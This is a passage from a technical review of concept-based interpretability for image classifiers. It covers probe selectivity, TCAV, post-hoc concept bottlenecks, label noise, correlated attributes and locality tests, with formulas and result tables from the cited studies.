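Hewitt and Liang proposed a check on probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They worked on language, where a probe for parts of speech might simply memorise that "walk" is a verb. In a control task, every word gets a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and researchers train a second probe to predict these tags. They then compute

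selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

A probe that is equally accurate on the real task and on a control task with randomly assigned labels may simply be memorising words. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes had a larger gap between the two accuracies than small neural networks with similar accuracy on parts of speech, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

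For traffic signs, a natural equivalent is to toss a coin for each of the 43 classes and label every image in that class with the result. Suppose a probe scores 97% on "red border" and 95% on the coin tosses, a selectivity of two points. The activations would then identify the class so well that a probe could read almost any property shared by all images in a class, including a randomly assigned label.

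Researchers still check probes against controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict language models' success or failure from their activations at different positions in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, so the control probe can learn only how often each position leads to success. All 50 probes in the main experiments did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

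On signs, this would mean shuffling the attribute labels within each class. With labels such as "120 is legible", a probe that does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones must use something that varies between images of the same sign. Class-level labels are identical for every image in a class, so shuffling changes nothing and the selectivity is zero however good the probe is. Such labels therefore cannot show that a probe detects anything beyond the class.

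A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Two earlier papers give reasons for caution. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), the best possible model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which returns the tag it saw in training and guesses the most frequent tag for new words. The control score therefore measures how well a probe can memorise, not how well it could learn another real property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes received activations from a network with random weights, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. A better sign classifier would make the coin-toss labels easier for a probe to predict, which would lower selectivity even if the classifier encoded "red border"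 just as well as before.

Even a highly selective probe can show at most that the classifier encodes an attribute, because researchers attach the probe after training and the classifier doesn't use the probe's output to predict the class.

### TCAV: how the class score reacts to a direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, also tested how the class score changes when the activations change. A user defines "striped" by collecting pictures of striped things (as few as 30 were enough in some experiments) and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to this classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

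Let h(a) be the score for "zebra" as a function of a layer's activations a. The sensitivity of the score to stripes in image x is

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

This is the rate at which the score changes when the activations move a tiny step along v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which the rate is positive:

TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even two random sets. To guard against meaningless results, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep the attribute only if the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. In two widely used networks, red was important for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

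The TCAV score counts images and does not measure the size of the effect. If moving along v raises the zebra score only slightly, but does so for every zebra image, the TCAV score is 1. The TCAV score also describes a class as a whole, so it cannot explain why the network classified a particular photograph as a zebra.

A more serious problem is that v may point towards something other than the attribute. Imagine a layer with two activations, r for redness and q for roundness. The examples of "red" are speed-limit signs, which are all round, and the random pictures contain few round things. Both activations help to separate the two sets, so the classifier might learn v = (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the class score is 2q and ignores redness completely. Its gradient is (0, 2), and

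S(x) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

for every image. The TCAV score for "red" is 1. The significance test does not catch the mistake, because v leans towards roundness whichever random pictures the user draws.

In one demonstration, Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO". The top three were pinstripes, probably because the people in the example pictures of CEOs wore suits or ties. Kim and colleagues sensibly suggest using such rankings to find biases in the examples, but the result also means that the "CEO" vector partly represents clothing.

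Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found the same problem with attributes of faces. "Beard" and "necktie" often occur together in photographs of men, and their vectors point in similar directions. When the researchers used the ordinary "necktie" vector to add a tie with an image generator, it could add a moustache as well. Their remedy is to learn all the vectors together with a penalty on the angles between them:

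loss = loss for finding the attributes + α · ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is a vector, and the penalty is zero when all the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The penalty was tested on faces and on computer-generated birds in which each beak type had a 70% chance of appearing with a particular tail type. The vectors ended up at or near right angles and still separated images with and without each attribute almost as well as before.

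This is useful for editing images, but it creates a difficulty for TCAV, whose score depends on the vector's direction. If a vector can turn considerably and still detect its attribute, detection accuracy does not determine which direction is right. Requiring the vectors to be perpendicular does not determine it either. On real German signs, "octagon" and "STOP" always occur together, so these signs cannot show which of two perpendicular directions stands for the shape and which for the word.

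### Different example pictures, different explanations

The choice of example pictures matters even when a user follows the procedure exactly. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained a network that assigns photographs to 365 kinds of scene. They did this twice with the same methods, changing only the probe dataset, which is the set of labelled images that define the attributes. The two probe datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103.

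For each of 32 attributes that were reasonably common in ADE20k and Pascal combined, one vector was learned from each dataset. Most vectors detected their attribute well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 92% in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same attribute was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. For "bag" it was 0.006. The two vectors were therefore almost unrelated, and a TCAV score computed with one gives little information about the score computed with the other.

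Other methods were just as sensitive to the choice of labelled dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicts the network's answer from the objects labelled in each image. With ADE20k, the most important objects for "hockey arena" were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard. With Pascal, they were a plaything and a road. A method that names individual activations gave 60 of 123 activations very different names depending on the dataset. It labelled one "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

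This may be partly because the datasets contain different things. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. For road signs, that would mean defining "red" with images of signs photographed from a car instead of pictures of tomatoes and fire engines. However, real signs bring back the problem of attributes that occur together. Synthetic signs would avoid it, as long as they look enough like real ones.

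### Attributes that are harder to learn than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that attributes are often harder to learn than the classes they are used to explain, whereas one would expect beds to be easier to learn than bedrooms if a network recognises a bedroom by its bed. They measured learnability by normalised average precision, which summarises how many of a detector's positive predictions are correct and treats all attributes and classes as equally rare. The median was 7.6% for the attributes in Broden, a large collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5% for the scenes. For CUB, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

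The bird figure can be reconciled with the 97% attribute accuracy of Koh and colleagues' networks because it comes from a much stricter measure. The normalisation treats every bird attribute as if it were present in one image out of 200. At that rate, a detector that found every case and gave a false alarm on 3% of the other images would be right only about one time in seven when it reported the attribute.

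The comparison also favours the classes, because the scene network learned them by adjusting all its layers, whereas each attribute had only a linear classifier on fixed features from a network trained on ImageNet. Using features from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference, but those features were also fixed. An attribute might therefore score badly here even if it is easy to learn.

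The results matter more for explanations that rely on such linear classifiers. One method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, which scored between 9.6% and 39.9%. All ten scenes that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined had at least one attribute in their explanation that was harder to detect than the scene itself. Their claim that learnability is a necessary condition for a correct explanation is too strong, since a network can use a faint and unreliable sign of a bathtub as one clue among many. But if a detector often misses bathtubs in bathrooms that the network recognises, the presence of a bathtub is unlikely to fully explain the network's answer.

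### Bottlenecks added after training

A post-hoc bottleneck puts the attribute directions between the finished network and a new class output. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced this method to avoid having to label attributes throughout the training data. They stack the attribute vectors into a matrix D and compute the attribute values and the class as

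ĉ = D·a

ŷ = softmax(W·ĉ + b)

where softmax turns the class scores into probabilities. The original network stays frozen, and training fits only W and b. The vectors can come from another labelled dataset or from text, with the help of a vision-language model.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that any network can be converted in this way without losing performance. According to *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), accuracy often falls significantly unless the model also has a residual, an extra path from the activations to the class. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes one version:

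ŷ = softmax(W·[ĉ | a] + b)

The class output here also receives all the original activations so, as in M-CDIA, it can ignore the attributes.

When a post-hoc bottleneck has no residual, its class output depends on the values named after attributes, whereas a probe does not show that the classifier uses the attributes. However, this explanation applies only to the new class output, and the original network may have reached the same answer in another way. The values also may not measure the attributes they are named after.

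Newer methods make the second problem more pressing because they need no human labels. The label-free method trains the bottleneck to reproduce CLIP's scores for written attributes. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead extracts directions from the activations first, then uses a multimodal language model to name them. With either method, someone still has to check that the value called "red" varies with redness.

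### Why random directions work almost as well

High class accuracy cannot replace that check. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, built bottlenecks from random directions. They drew each vector's entries from a normal distribution, scaled the vector to length 1, froze it, and trained only a linear class output on the resulting values. They tested these bottlenecks on CUB birds, two collections of small everyday photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and synthetic objects. As they added directions, class accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks of the same size with named attributes did only marginally better.

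The reason is that enough random measurements of the activations allow the class output to recover them. Suppose the activations vary in only two independent ways, z₁ and z₂, and the bottleneck has two meaningless values, which someone has labelled "round" and "yellow":

"round" = 0.6·z₁ + 0.8·z₂

"yellow" = 0.8·z₁ − 0.6·z₂

Neither "round" nor "yellow" has anything to do with its name, but 0.6 × "round" + 0.8 × "yellow" equals z₁ exactly, and 0.8 × "round" − 0.6 × "yellow" equals z₂. If the original class score was 3·z₂, the new class output can compute it as 2.4 × "round" − 1.8 × "yellow". Accuracy is unchanged, but a user who reads the weights will conclude that round objects that are not yellow tend to belong to this class.

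Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general case. Let the network have d activations that lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, so that a = U·z for some list z of m numbers. A random matrix P with K rows produces K bottleneck values, c = P·a. If K is at least m, the matrix PU can be undone with probability 1, and

a = U·(PU)⁺·c

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, the matrix that undoes PU. The class output can combine this step with the original classifier. Both are linear here, so a single linear layer is enough.

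Real activations need not lie in a flat subspace. For activations that lie on a curved surface, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, under which random projections roughly preserve the distances between points. The number of random directions needed grows in proportion to the number of independent ways the activations vary, but only with the logarithm of d. Undoing the projection may take a more complex class output, so this part of the argument shows what is possible but does not guarantee that training finds it. In the experiments, though, linear reconstruction of the activations did improve with more directions.

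The argument holds only if the bottleneck is large enough. Accuracy was much lower with only a few random directions, so high accuracy from a handful of attributes is harder to dismiss as evidence that their names are right. When there are hundreds of attributes, high accuracy is almost no evidence of this.

### Replacing the learned classifier with the correct rule

The class output in these models learns to work with whatever attribute values it receives, which hides errors in those values. Schmalwasser and colleagues exposed the errors by replacing the class output with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the attributes are right. The task was to classify synthetic images of single objects from a dataset called Elements, in which each object has a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. Random guessing would be right 1 time in 36 (2.8%).

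First, they learned the attribute directions from four sets of correctly labelled images. The closest match showed single objects, two other sets showed several objects at once, and the least similar set contained images such as abstract patterns. They then kept the single-object images and used either true labels with 25% random errors or labels from the vision models CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO.

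| How the attributes were learned | Attribute accuracy | Class accuracy, learned classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the attribute | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the attribute | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Unlike images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
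| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy does not show whether the attributes are good. The correct rule gets only 21% right with directions learned from unlike images, and 4% with labels from Grounding DINO, which is barely better than guessing. The learned classifier must be using patterns in the values that do not match the attributes' names.

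Schmalwasser and colleagues call this a failure of faithfulness, by which they mean how closely the values match the true attributes. Faithfulness can also mean that an explanation reports what the output depended on. The explanation "red, striped, square" could be faithful in this second sense, listing the very values that decided the class, and still be misleading because the value called "red" does not measure red. Leakage is a separate problem, since in their tests the learned classifier exploited extra information even when all the attributes were correct.

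Attribute accuracy is a poor guide to class accuracy (last column). With Grounding DINO's labels, attribute accuracy is 85% but class accuracy is 4%. Grounding DINO often failed to detect attributes that were present. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so marking nearly every attribute "absent" may have produced the high score, but it does not help to identify the object. In the second row, attribute accuracy is only 70% but the rule works. The values may be shifted by a constant amount, so that they fall on the wrong side of the threshold but still rank red above blue for a red object.

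The same test works for German signs, because a table of attributes provides the correct rule. Heidemann and colleagues in effect ran it with their closest-row method, which got 97.66% right. If a post-hoc bottleneck for signs were far less accurate with this rule than with its learned one, its attribute values would not match their names. Passing the test is weaker evidence that they do match, because an attribute value can also track the sign's class rather than the attribute itself.

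When no attribute labels exist for the target images, Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest measuring how different the two sets of images look to the network. They train another classifier to tell from the activations which set an image comes from. If its error rate is ε, the estimated difference is

d = 2·(1 − 2ε)

The estimate is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never makes a mistake. On the synthetic objects, its correlation with the loss of attribute accuracy on the new images was above 0.9. The correlation was above 0.85 for CUB and Broden, the only two collections available to pair. The theory behind the estimate gives an upper limit on the error, so a large difference is a warning rather than proof that the attributes are wrong.

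### Why random label errors do less harm than systematic ones

With a quarter of the labels wrong at random, the correct rule still classified 98% of the objects. Suppose 100 objects are red and 100 are blue, and someone flips each label with a probability of 25%. About 75 of the red objects and 25 of the blue ones then have the label "red". A classifier trained on these labels should output about 0.75 for red objects and 0.25 for blue ones. These values are closer together than they would be with correct labels, but a threshold of 0.5 still separates the colours perfectly.

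If a vision model labels every striped object "red" and every plain one "not red", half of its labels may still be correct, but the mistakes depend on a property that the classifier trained on them can detect. It will learn to detect stripes, and more images labelled this way will only make it more confident.

Schmalwasser and colleagues express the difference in a formula. For a linear attribute output trained on labels c̃ when the true ones are c*, the remaining slope of the true training loss is proportional to the average of

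(c̃ − c*) · a

over the images. If the label errors are unrelated to the activations, the average is zero and the training ends where the true labels would have led. Random flips do not strictly meet this condition, because a flip can only turn "red" into "not red" or the reverse, so the error depends on the true colour. That is why the values in the example shrink towards 0.5. The threshold survives because flips are equally likely in both directions.

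The formula also implies that labelling models can be ranked by the correlation between their errors and the network's activations. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion. Under the correct rule, the order is reversed, with 4% for Grounding DINO, 54% for CLIP and 78% for DINOv3. The correlations are probably too close to rank the models. Computing them also requires the true labels, and anyone who has those can test the attributes directly.

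Grounding DINO's 4% is a poor guide to results on photographs, because the model learned from natural images and the test used geometric shapes on a white background. Debole and colleagues found that it labelled birds far better than synthetic shapes. However, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that all three models' errors on CUB still correlated significantly with the activations.

Human errors can be systematic as well. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues relabelled a sample of CUB photographs for 11 attributes, counting an attribute as present only if it was visible. They found that 18.2% of the original labels were wrong, and 93.4% of these errors marked an attribute as present when it could not be seen. Training probes on the original labels lowered the probes' accuracy by 13.1% in relative terms. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered it by only 9.3%, averaged over all their datasets.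 Even the random errors lowered accuracy more in these experiments than on the synthetic objects, perhaps because the probes had at most 500 training images, too few for the errors to average out.

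## Whether an attribute output responds to the attribute itself

Every image in the German benchmark is labelled with both "octagon" and "STOP" or with neither, so a network can get both labels right by detecting only the outline or only the word. Researchers cannot detect this with ordinary test images, because those contain the same pairing as the training images. To find out whether the "octagon" output responds to the outline, they have to alter the outline, find images with the outline or the word but not both, or trace which pixels the output depends on.

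The usual measure of how closely two attributes go together is the Pearson correlation between their labels. If one attribute is present in a share p of the images, the other in a share q, and both in a share b, it is

r = (b − pq) / √(p(1 − p) · q(1 − q))

The result is 1 if the two attributes are always present or absent together, 0 if knowing one doesn't help predict the other, and −1 if every image has exactly one of them. For example, the digit 1 appears on the 100 and 120 speed limits, and the digit 2 on the 20 and 120 limits. If all 43 classes were equally common, p and q would both be 2/43, b would be 1/43, and r would be 0.48. Heidemann and colleagues calculated the correlations for all their sign attributes in 2023 and report 0.64 for this pair, which is higher because the real classes differ in size. The most strongly correlated pairs include octagon and "STOP", yellow and square,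 and a white main area and a red border.

### Three tests for a stand-in

Heidemann and colleagues propose three ways to detect when a network uses one attribute to predict another. The most direct is to remove an attribute from images in which the network correctly detected it and count how often the output switches to "absent". In one CUB photograph they erased the bird's bill, and the network still predicted a black bill, an all-purpose bill shape and a bill shorter than the head, all with high confidence. Two of these predictions remained even when they erased the whole head. A single edited photograph is only an illustration, but the result is what one would expect from CUB's class-level labels, which train a network to predict parts even when they are not visible.

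The pointing game uses a heatmap for the attribute output instead of the class output. A hit is counted if the heatmap's strongest point lies inside the attribute's outline in the image. Someone must first draw these outlines, and neither the bird images nor the sign images have them.

The remaining test needs only labels. For each pair of attributes, it compares balanced accuracy on images where both are present or both absent with balanced accuracy on images where only one is present. An "octagon" output that detected the word "STOP" instead would fail on images with only one of the two. The comparison works only if the test images include all four combinations: both attributes, neither, only the first and only the second. This was true of 5,095 of the 6,216 pairs of bird attributes but only 18 of the 903 pairs of sign attributes, and octagon and "STOP" were not among those 18.

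For birds, the gap between the two accuracies was widest when correlations were near 1 or −1. When the correlation was strongly positive, the networks did worse on images where only one of the attributes was present. The results for the 18 sign pairs suggest the same trend, but their uncertainties are large.

When the labels come from a class table, a network could pass this test by recognising the class and looking up its attributes, since the 20 sign and the 100 sign each have their own row. The test can detect a network that infers one attribute from another, but not one that infers both from the class.

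Heidemann and colleagues looked more closely at the digits 1 and 2, the most strongly correlated of the 18 sign pairs. The "2" output was less accurate on images with only one of the two digits, while the "1" output was about equally accurate on both sets, which suggests that the "2" output relied partly on the 1. However, erasing the 1 from images did not change either output much, while erasing the 2 changed both. The effect also varied widely between networks trained from different random starting points, and in some, neither digit seemed to matter. The researchers suspect that other correlated features were involved. The accuracy comparison is also weak for this pair, because every image with a 2 but no 1 shows a 20 sign and every image with a 1 but no 2 shows a 100 sign, so it measures little more than how well the network tells those two signs apart.

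### Shapes that always appear together

To control the correlation between attributes, Heidemann and colleagues generated scenes containing two to four solids. The attributes were six shapes, while the solids' size, material and colour varied at random. In each training set of 10,000 images, they correlated one pair of shapes, then tested the network on images without that correlation.

One pair consisted of a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). With the full training set, accuracy on the icosphere did not fall until the correlation reached about 0.9. With less data, it fell at lower correlations. Accuracy on the torus did not fall. The next table shows the results for this pair and four others when the two shapes in each pair always appeared together in training.

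| Shapes always together in training | Accuracy on the first | Accuracy on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Torus and cube | 100.0% | 44.0% |
| Cone and cylinder | 98.5% | 44.5% |
| Torus and cone | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| Sphere and cube | 78.4% | 66.1% |

The values around 44% probably mean that one shape had completely replaced the other. If the test images contain two, three or four different shapes equally often, an output that reported an icosphere whenever there was a torus would be right in about 44% of them. In the last two rows, the network learned a mixture of both shapes. The outputs for the torus and the cone usually stayed accurate, which Heidemann and colleagues explain by the distinctive features of these shapes.

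They also used these scenes to check the three tests on a network trained on half the data with a correlation of 0.89, which they knew to be poor at recognising icospheres. All three tests revealed this weakness, but the network's accuracy on test images with the same correlation did not.

When every cube in the training images appeared with a torus, accuracy on cylinders also fell, to 77.2%, perhaps because the network no longer learned features that cubes and cylinders normally share. Training a separate network for each shape restored accuracy on cylinders to about 98% but left accuracy on cubes at 44%. Separate modules, like those Heidemann later built for signs, can therefore keep a problem with one attribute from affecting the others, but they cannot distinguish two attributes that always appear together in the training images.

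If a few images contain one attribute without the other, giving those images more weight in training helps. At a correlation of 0.94, a weight of 14 raised accuracy on icospheres from 71.9% to 80.6%, and a weight of 18 raised accuracy on cubes from 75.6% to 83.2%. If each shape appears in half the images, a correlation of 0.94 means that only 3% of images contain one shape without the other. A weight of 14 makes those images count for about 30% of the total. No images separate the octagon from "STOP", so someone would have to add artificial ones, such as the diamond-shaped stop signs described earlier.

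Correlations between attributes can also be useful. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, use them to extend a user's correction of one attribute to related ones, since a bird with grey wings probably has a grey tail too. They treat similar representations of related attributes as a good sign. On a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour, the TCAV vector for every digit was closest to the vector for its colour. But a network that could not tell the digit from the colour would produce the same result.

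### Birds with one attribute replaced

Removing a bill leaves an image unlike any real bird. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces one attribute with another, for example by giving a Blue Jay a yellow crown. An image generator asked for such a bird tends to draw an ordinary Blue Jay, so the method generates two images in parallel, one of the jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown. The generator starts from noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the method averages the two noise predictions wherever they are similar, but it averages less towards the end so that each image can develop its own details. A vision-language model and people then filtered the results, leaving 38,400 images that cover 33 species and 768 combinations of species and new attribute.

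The table shows how often several models trained on CUB detected the new attribute and how often they correctly left out the old one. The last column gives their attribute accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs.

| Model | New attribute detected | Old attribute left out | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent training | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
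| Independent training, image-level labels | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| One network per attribute | 0.4% | 100% | 79.4% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

The independently trained bottleneck, which is almost 97% accurate on ordinary photographs, still predicted the old attribute for 48% of the images. A bottleneck model predicted "blue crown" for the jay with the yellow crown, along with the other usual Blue Jay attributes. Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer attributes from the species.

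They also point out that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. That comparison is too harsh, because most attributes are rare and a cautious model will often output "absent". The networks trained separately for each attribute output "absent" almost every time. The old attributes are better evidence, because even if networks trained on photographs do worse on generated images in general, that would not explain why they so often report the attribute that the species normally has and this bird lacks. A bottleneck trained with image-level labels made this mistake in only 26% of the images, though it was no better at detecting the new attribute.

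CLIP and similar models, which were not trained on CUB's labels, had a slightly different task in which they chose one attribute from a group, such as crown colours, or none. They chose the new attribute in 39 to 47% of the images and the old one in 18 to 27%. People chose the new attribute in 92% of the images, and random guessing would choose it in 9%.

### Heatmaps of birds and playing cards

Margeloiu and colleagues used heatmaps to look for the pixels that influenced each attribute output. They chose CUB photographs for which their bottleneck models had predicted the attributes correctly. The heatmap for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. The "leg colour" result was the same with joint and independent training and with three heatmap methods. Joint training therefore cannot be the only cause, although it caused much of the leakage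 in their other experiment.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, replied that the fault may lie in the bird labels rather than in bottleneck models. They generated images that each showed three playing cards. The attributes were the individual cards, such as "Four of Clubs", and the classes were poker hands, such as a pair or a flush. In one dataset they drew the cards at random from all 52. In another they chose the cards so that each hand was equally common, but many combinations could still form the same hand. In the third, each of the six hands always consisted of the same three cards, so the labels were class-level. This dataset had only 11 different cards.

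For each attribute, the researchers measured how much of the positive relevance, the heatmap's evidence for the attribute, fell on the right card. In the first two datasets, the share was 70 to 80% for most cards. A network trained without attribute labels reached 30 to 40%, about what an even spread over three cards would give. With class-level labels, most attributes had a low share, even though the network predicted 99.99% of attributes correctly.

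The exceptions fit the explanation that the network learns to distinguish a card only if it appears with different cards in different hands. The Two and Four of Hearts appear only in the straight flush, so no image shows one without the other, and the network does not need to tell them apart. The Four of Clubs appears with two other fours in one hand and with a three and a five in another. Its relevance fell mostly on the right card, as did that of the Four of Spades, which also appears in two hands.

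The Five of Clubs also had a high share, but the outputs for the Five of Diamonds and the Ten of Hearts placed their relevance on the Five of Clubs too. The network had apparently learned to use that card to recognise the whole hand. A high share for one attribute therefore means little unless the other attributes' relevance falls elsewhere. Furby and colleagues found the same problem in chest X-rays. A network trained on class-level labels used nearly the same region for every finding, which gave it a better score for "lung opacity" than a network trained on image-level labels.

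Leakage can occur even when relevance is in the right place. In the class-level card set, the value of the "Four of Clubs" output was a good predictor of whether the Six and Nine of Diamonds were present, although those cards never appear with the Four of Clubs. The output depended mostly on the right card, but its exact value also carried information about the hand.

Heatmaps are uncertain evidence because different methods can give different results. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing methods might be unsuitable for attribute outputs, and Heidemann and colleagues advise using the pointing game only alongside other tests. The bird and card studies used different heatmap methods, so the contrast between them is not due to the data alone. The comparison within the card study is more reliable because the network design and heatmap method stayed the same while the card combinations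 changed.

For the randomly drawn cards, the accuracy is better evidence than the heatmaps. Knowing the other two cards barely helps predict whether the Four of Clubs is present, and always answering "absent" would be right 94.2% of the time. The network was right 99.93% of the time, which it could hardly have done without detecting the cards themselves. When attributes vary independently, high attribute accuracy shows that the outputs respond to them.

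For birds, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* avoids heatmaps by computing each attribute's score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so the location behind the score is known exactly. A location counts as correct if it lies close to the relevant body part. With class-level labels, the location was correct for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes, because the network often used the head to predict the colour or pattern of other parts. With image-level labels, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but only 8% for tails and 4% for legs. Labelling each photograph separately therefore did not solve the problem Margeloiu and colleagues noticed with legs.

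### Three measures of locality

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ask whether an attribute output depends only on the region that shows the attribute. They call this property locality and measure it in three ways. Let gⱼ(x), a number between 0 and 1, be the output for attribute j on image x.

Locality leakage = max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|, over all images x′ that match x inside the region of attribute j

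Locality intervention = max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|, over all images x′ in the dataset with the same label for j

Locality masking = |gⱼ(x with one region blacked out) − gⱼ(x)|

Each measure is an average over the attributes. The masking measure compares the effect of blacking out the attribute's own region with the effect of blacking out an unrelated region. Locality leakage, which differs from the leakage discussed so far, measures how far someone could push the output by changing pixels outside the attribute's region, for example by altering the background until the output for "red border" flips.

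Raman and colleagues tested networks on simple images with a triangle or a square in each of several places. The shapes varied independently, and every network predicted all the attributes correctly. Locality leakage was still at least 0.4, and it exceeded 0.9 in networks with seven layers. It rose with depth even when the researchers held the number of parameters constant. This shows that the outputs can be manipulated, but the search may produce images that no camera would record, so the result is weak evidence of what the outputs depend on in ordinary images.

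Locality intervention uses only real images from the dataset. Its score fell as the training set included more combinations of attributes. With half the available combinations, the score was 0.06 for the simple shapes and 0.14 for birds and everyday scenes. But any output that matches its labels perfectly scores 0, whichever pixels it uses. On birds with class-level labels, a model could score 0 by identifying the species and looking up its attributes.

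Masking comes closest to testing whether the output responds to the attribute. The table gives the average change for two kinds of model.

| Images | Model | Own region blacked out | Unrelated region blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | Concept bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Simple shapes | Concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Birds | Concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
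| Everyday scenes | Concept bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | Concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On bird images, the choice of which region to hide hardly affects the attribute outputs. In one example, the network's prediction of the tail colour stayed the same after the tail was hidden. The audit of CUB found a similar result when it blurred body parts. Blurring the relevant part lowered the output of a concept embedding model by only 0.034 on average, and a random blur caused half that drop.

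The bottleneck for simple shapes has a locality leakage of 1.0, the maximum, but it responds about ten times as strongly to an attribute's own region as to an unrelated one. In ordinary use, its outputs therefore depend mostly on the attribute's own region, although an attacker could change them by altering other parts of the image.

Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models, among others, partly because these models had lower locality leakage on the simple shapes, at 0.72. The masking results are evidence against this recommendation. The embedding model responded almost equally to both regions on the same shapes, and barely responded to either on birds. Ignoring the rest of the image does not make an output a better detector if it also stays the same when its attribute disappears.

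They also prove that correlated attributes make such failures possible. Suppose a network already knows some attributes perfectly, and s of their values each point to the value of another attribute with a probability of at least 1 − α. If each of these clues occurs in at least a share β of the images, then some rule can predict the other attribute from the clues alone with an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s

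For example, if ten clues are each 98% reliable and each occur independently in 30% of images, the probability that an image contains none of them is 0.7¹⁰, and the error is at most 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 4.8%. The theorem shows that an output can be accurate without using its own attribute. It doesn't show that training will produce such an output, but the swapped birds are evidence that training often does.

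### Information that spreads from one part to another

An attribute output for the bill might depend on the wings even if it receives activations only from the bill's position in the image, because those activations may already contain information from the rest of the bird. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) call this effect metonymy, after the figure of speech in which something associated with a thing stands for the thing itself. They studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly update the activations for each patch with information from the others.

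Researchers compared two ways of isolating a part such as the head. In late masking, the network processes the whole image, and the researchers then keep only the activations at the head's position. In early masking, they stop the head's patches and other parts from exchanging information, starting at the first layer. For both methods, they trained linear probes to predict all the attributes from one part at a time. Part specificity is the average precision of the probes that use the part an attribute describes, minus that of the probes that use other parts. The difference is zero if, for example, wing colour is as easy to predict from the head as from the wing.

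| Network | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

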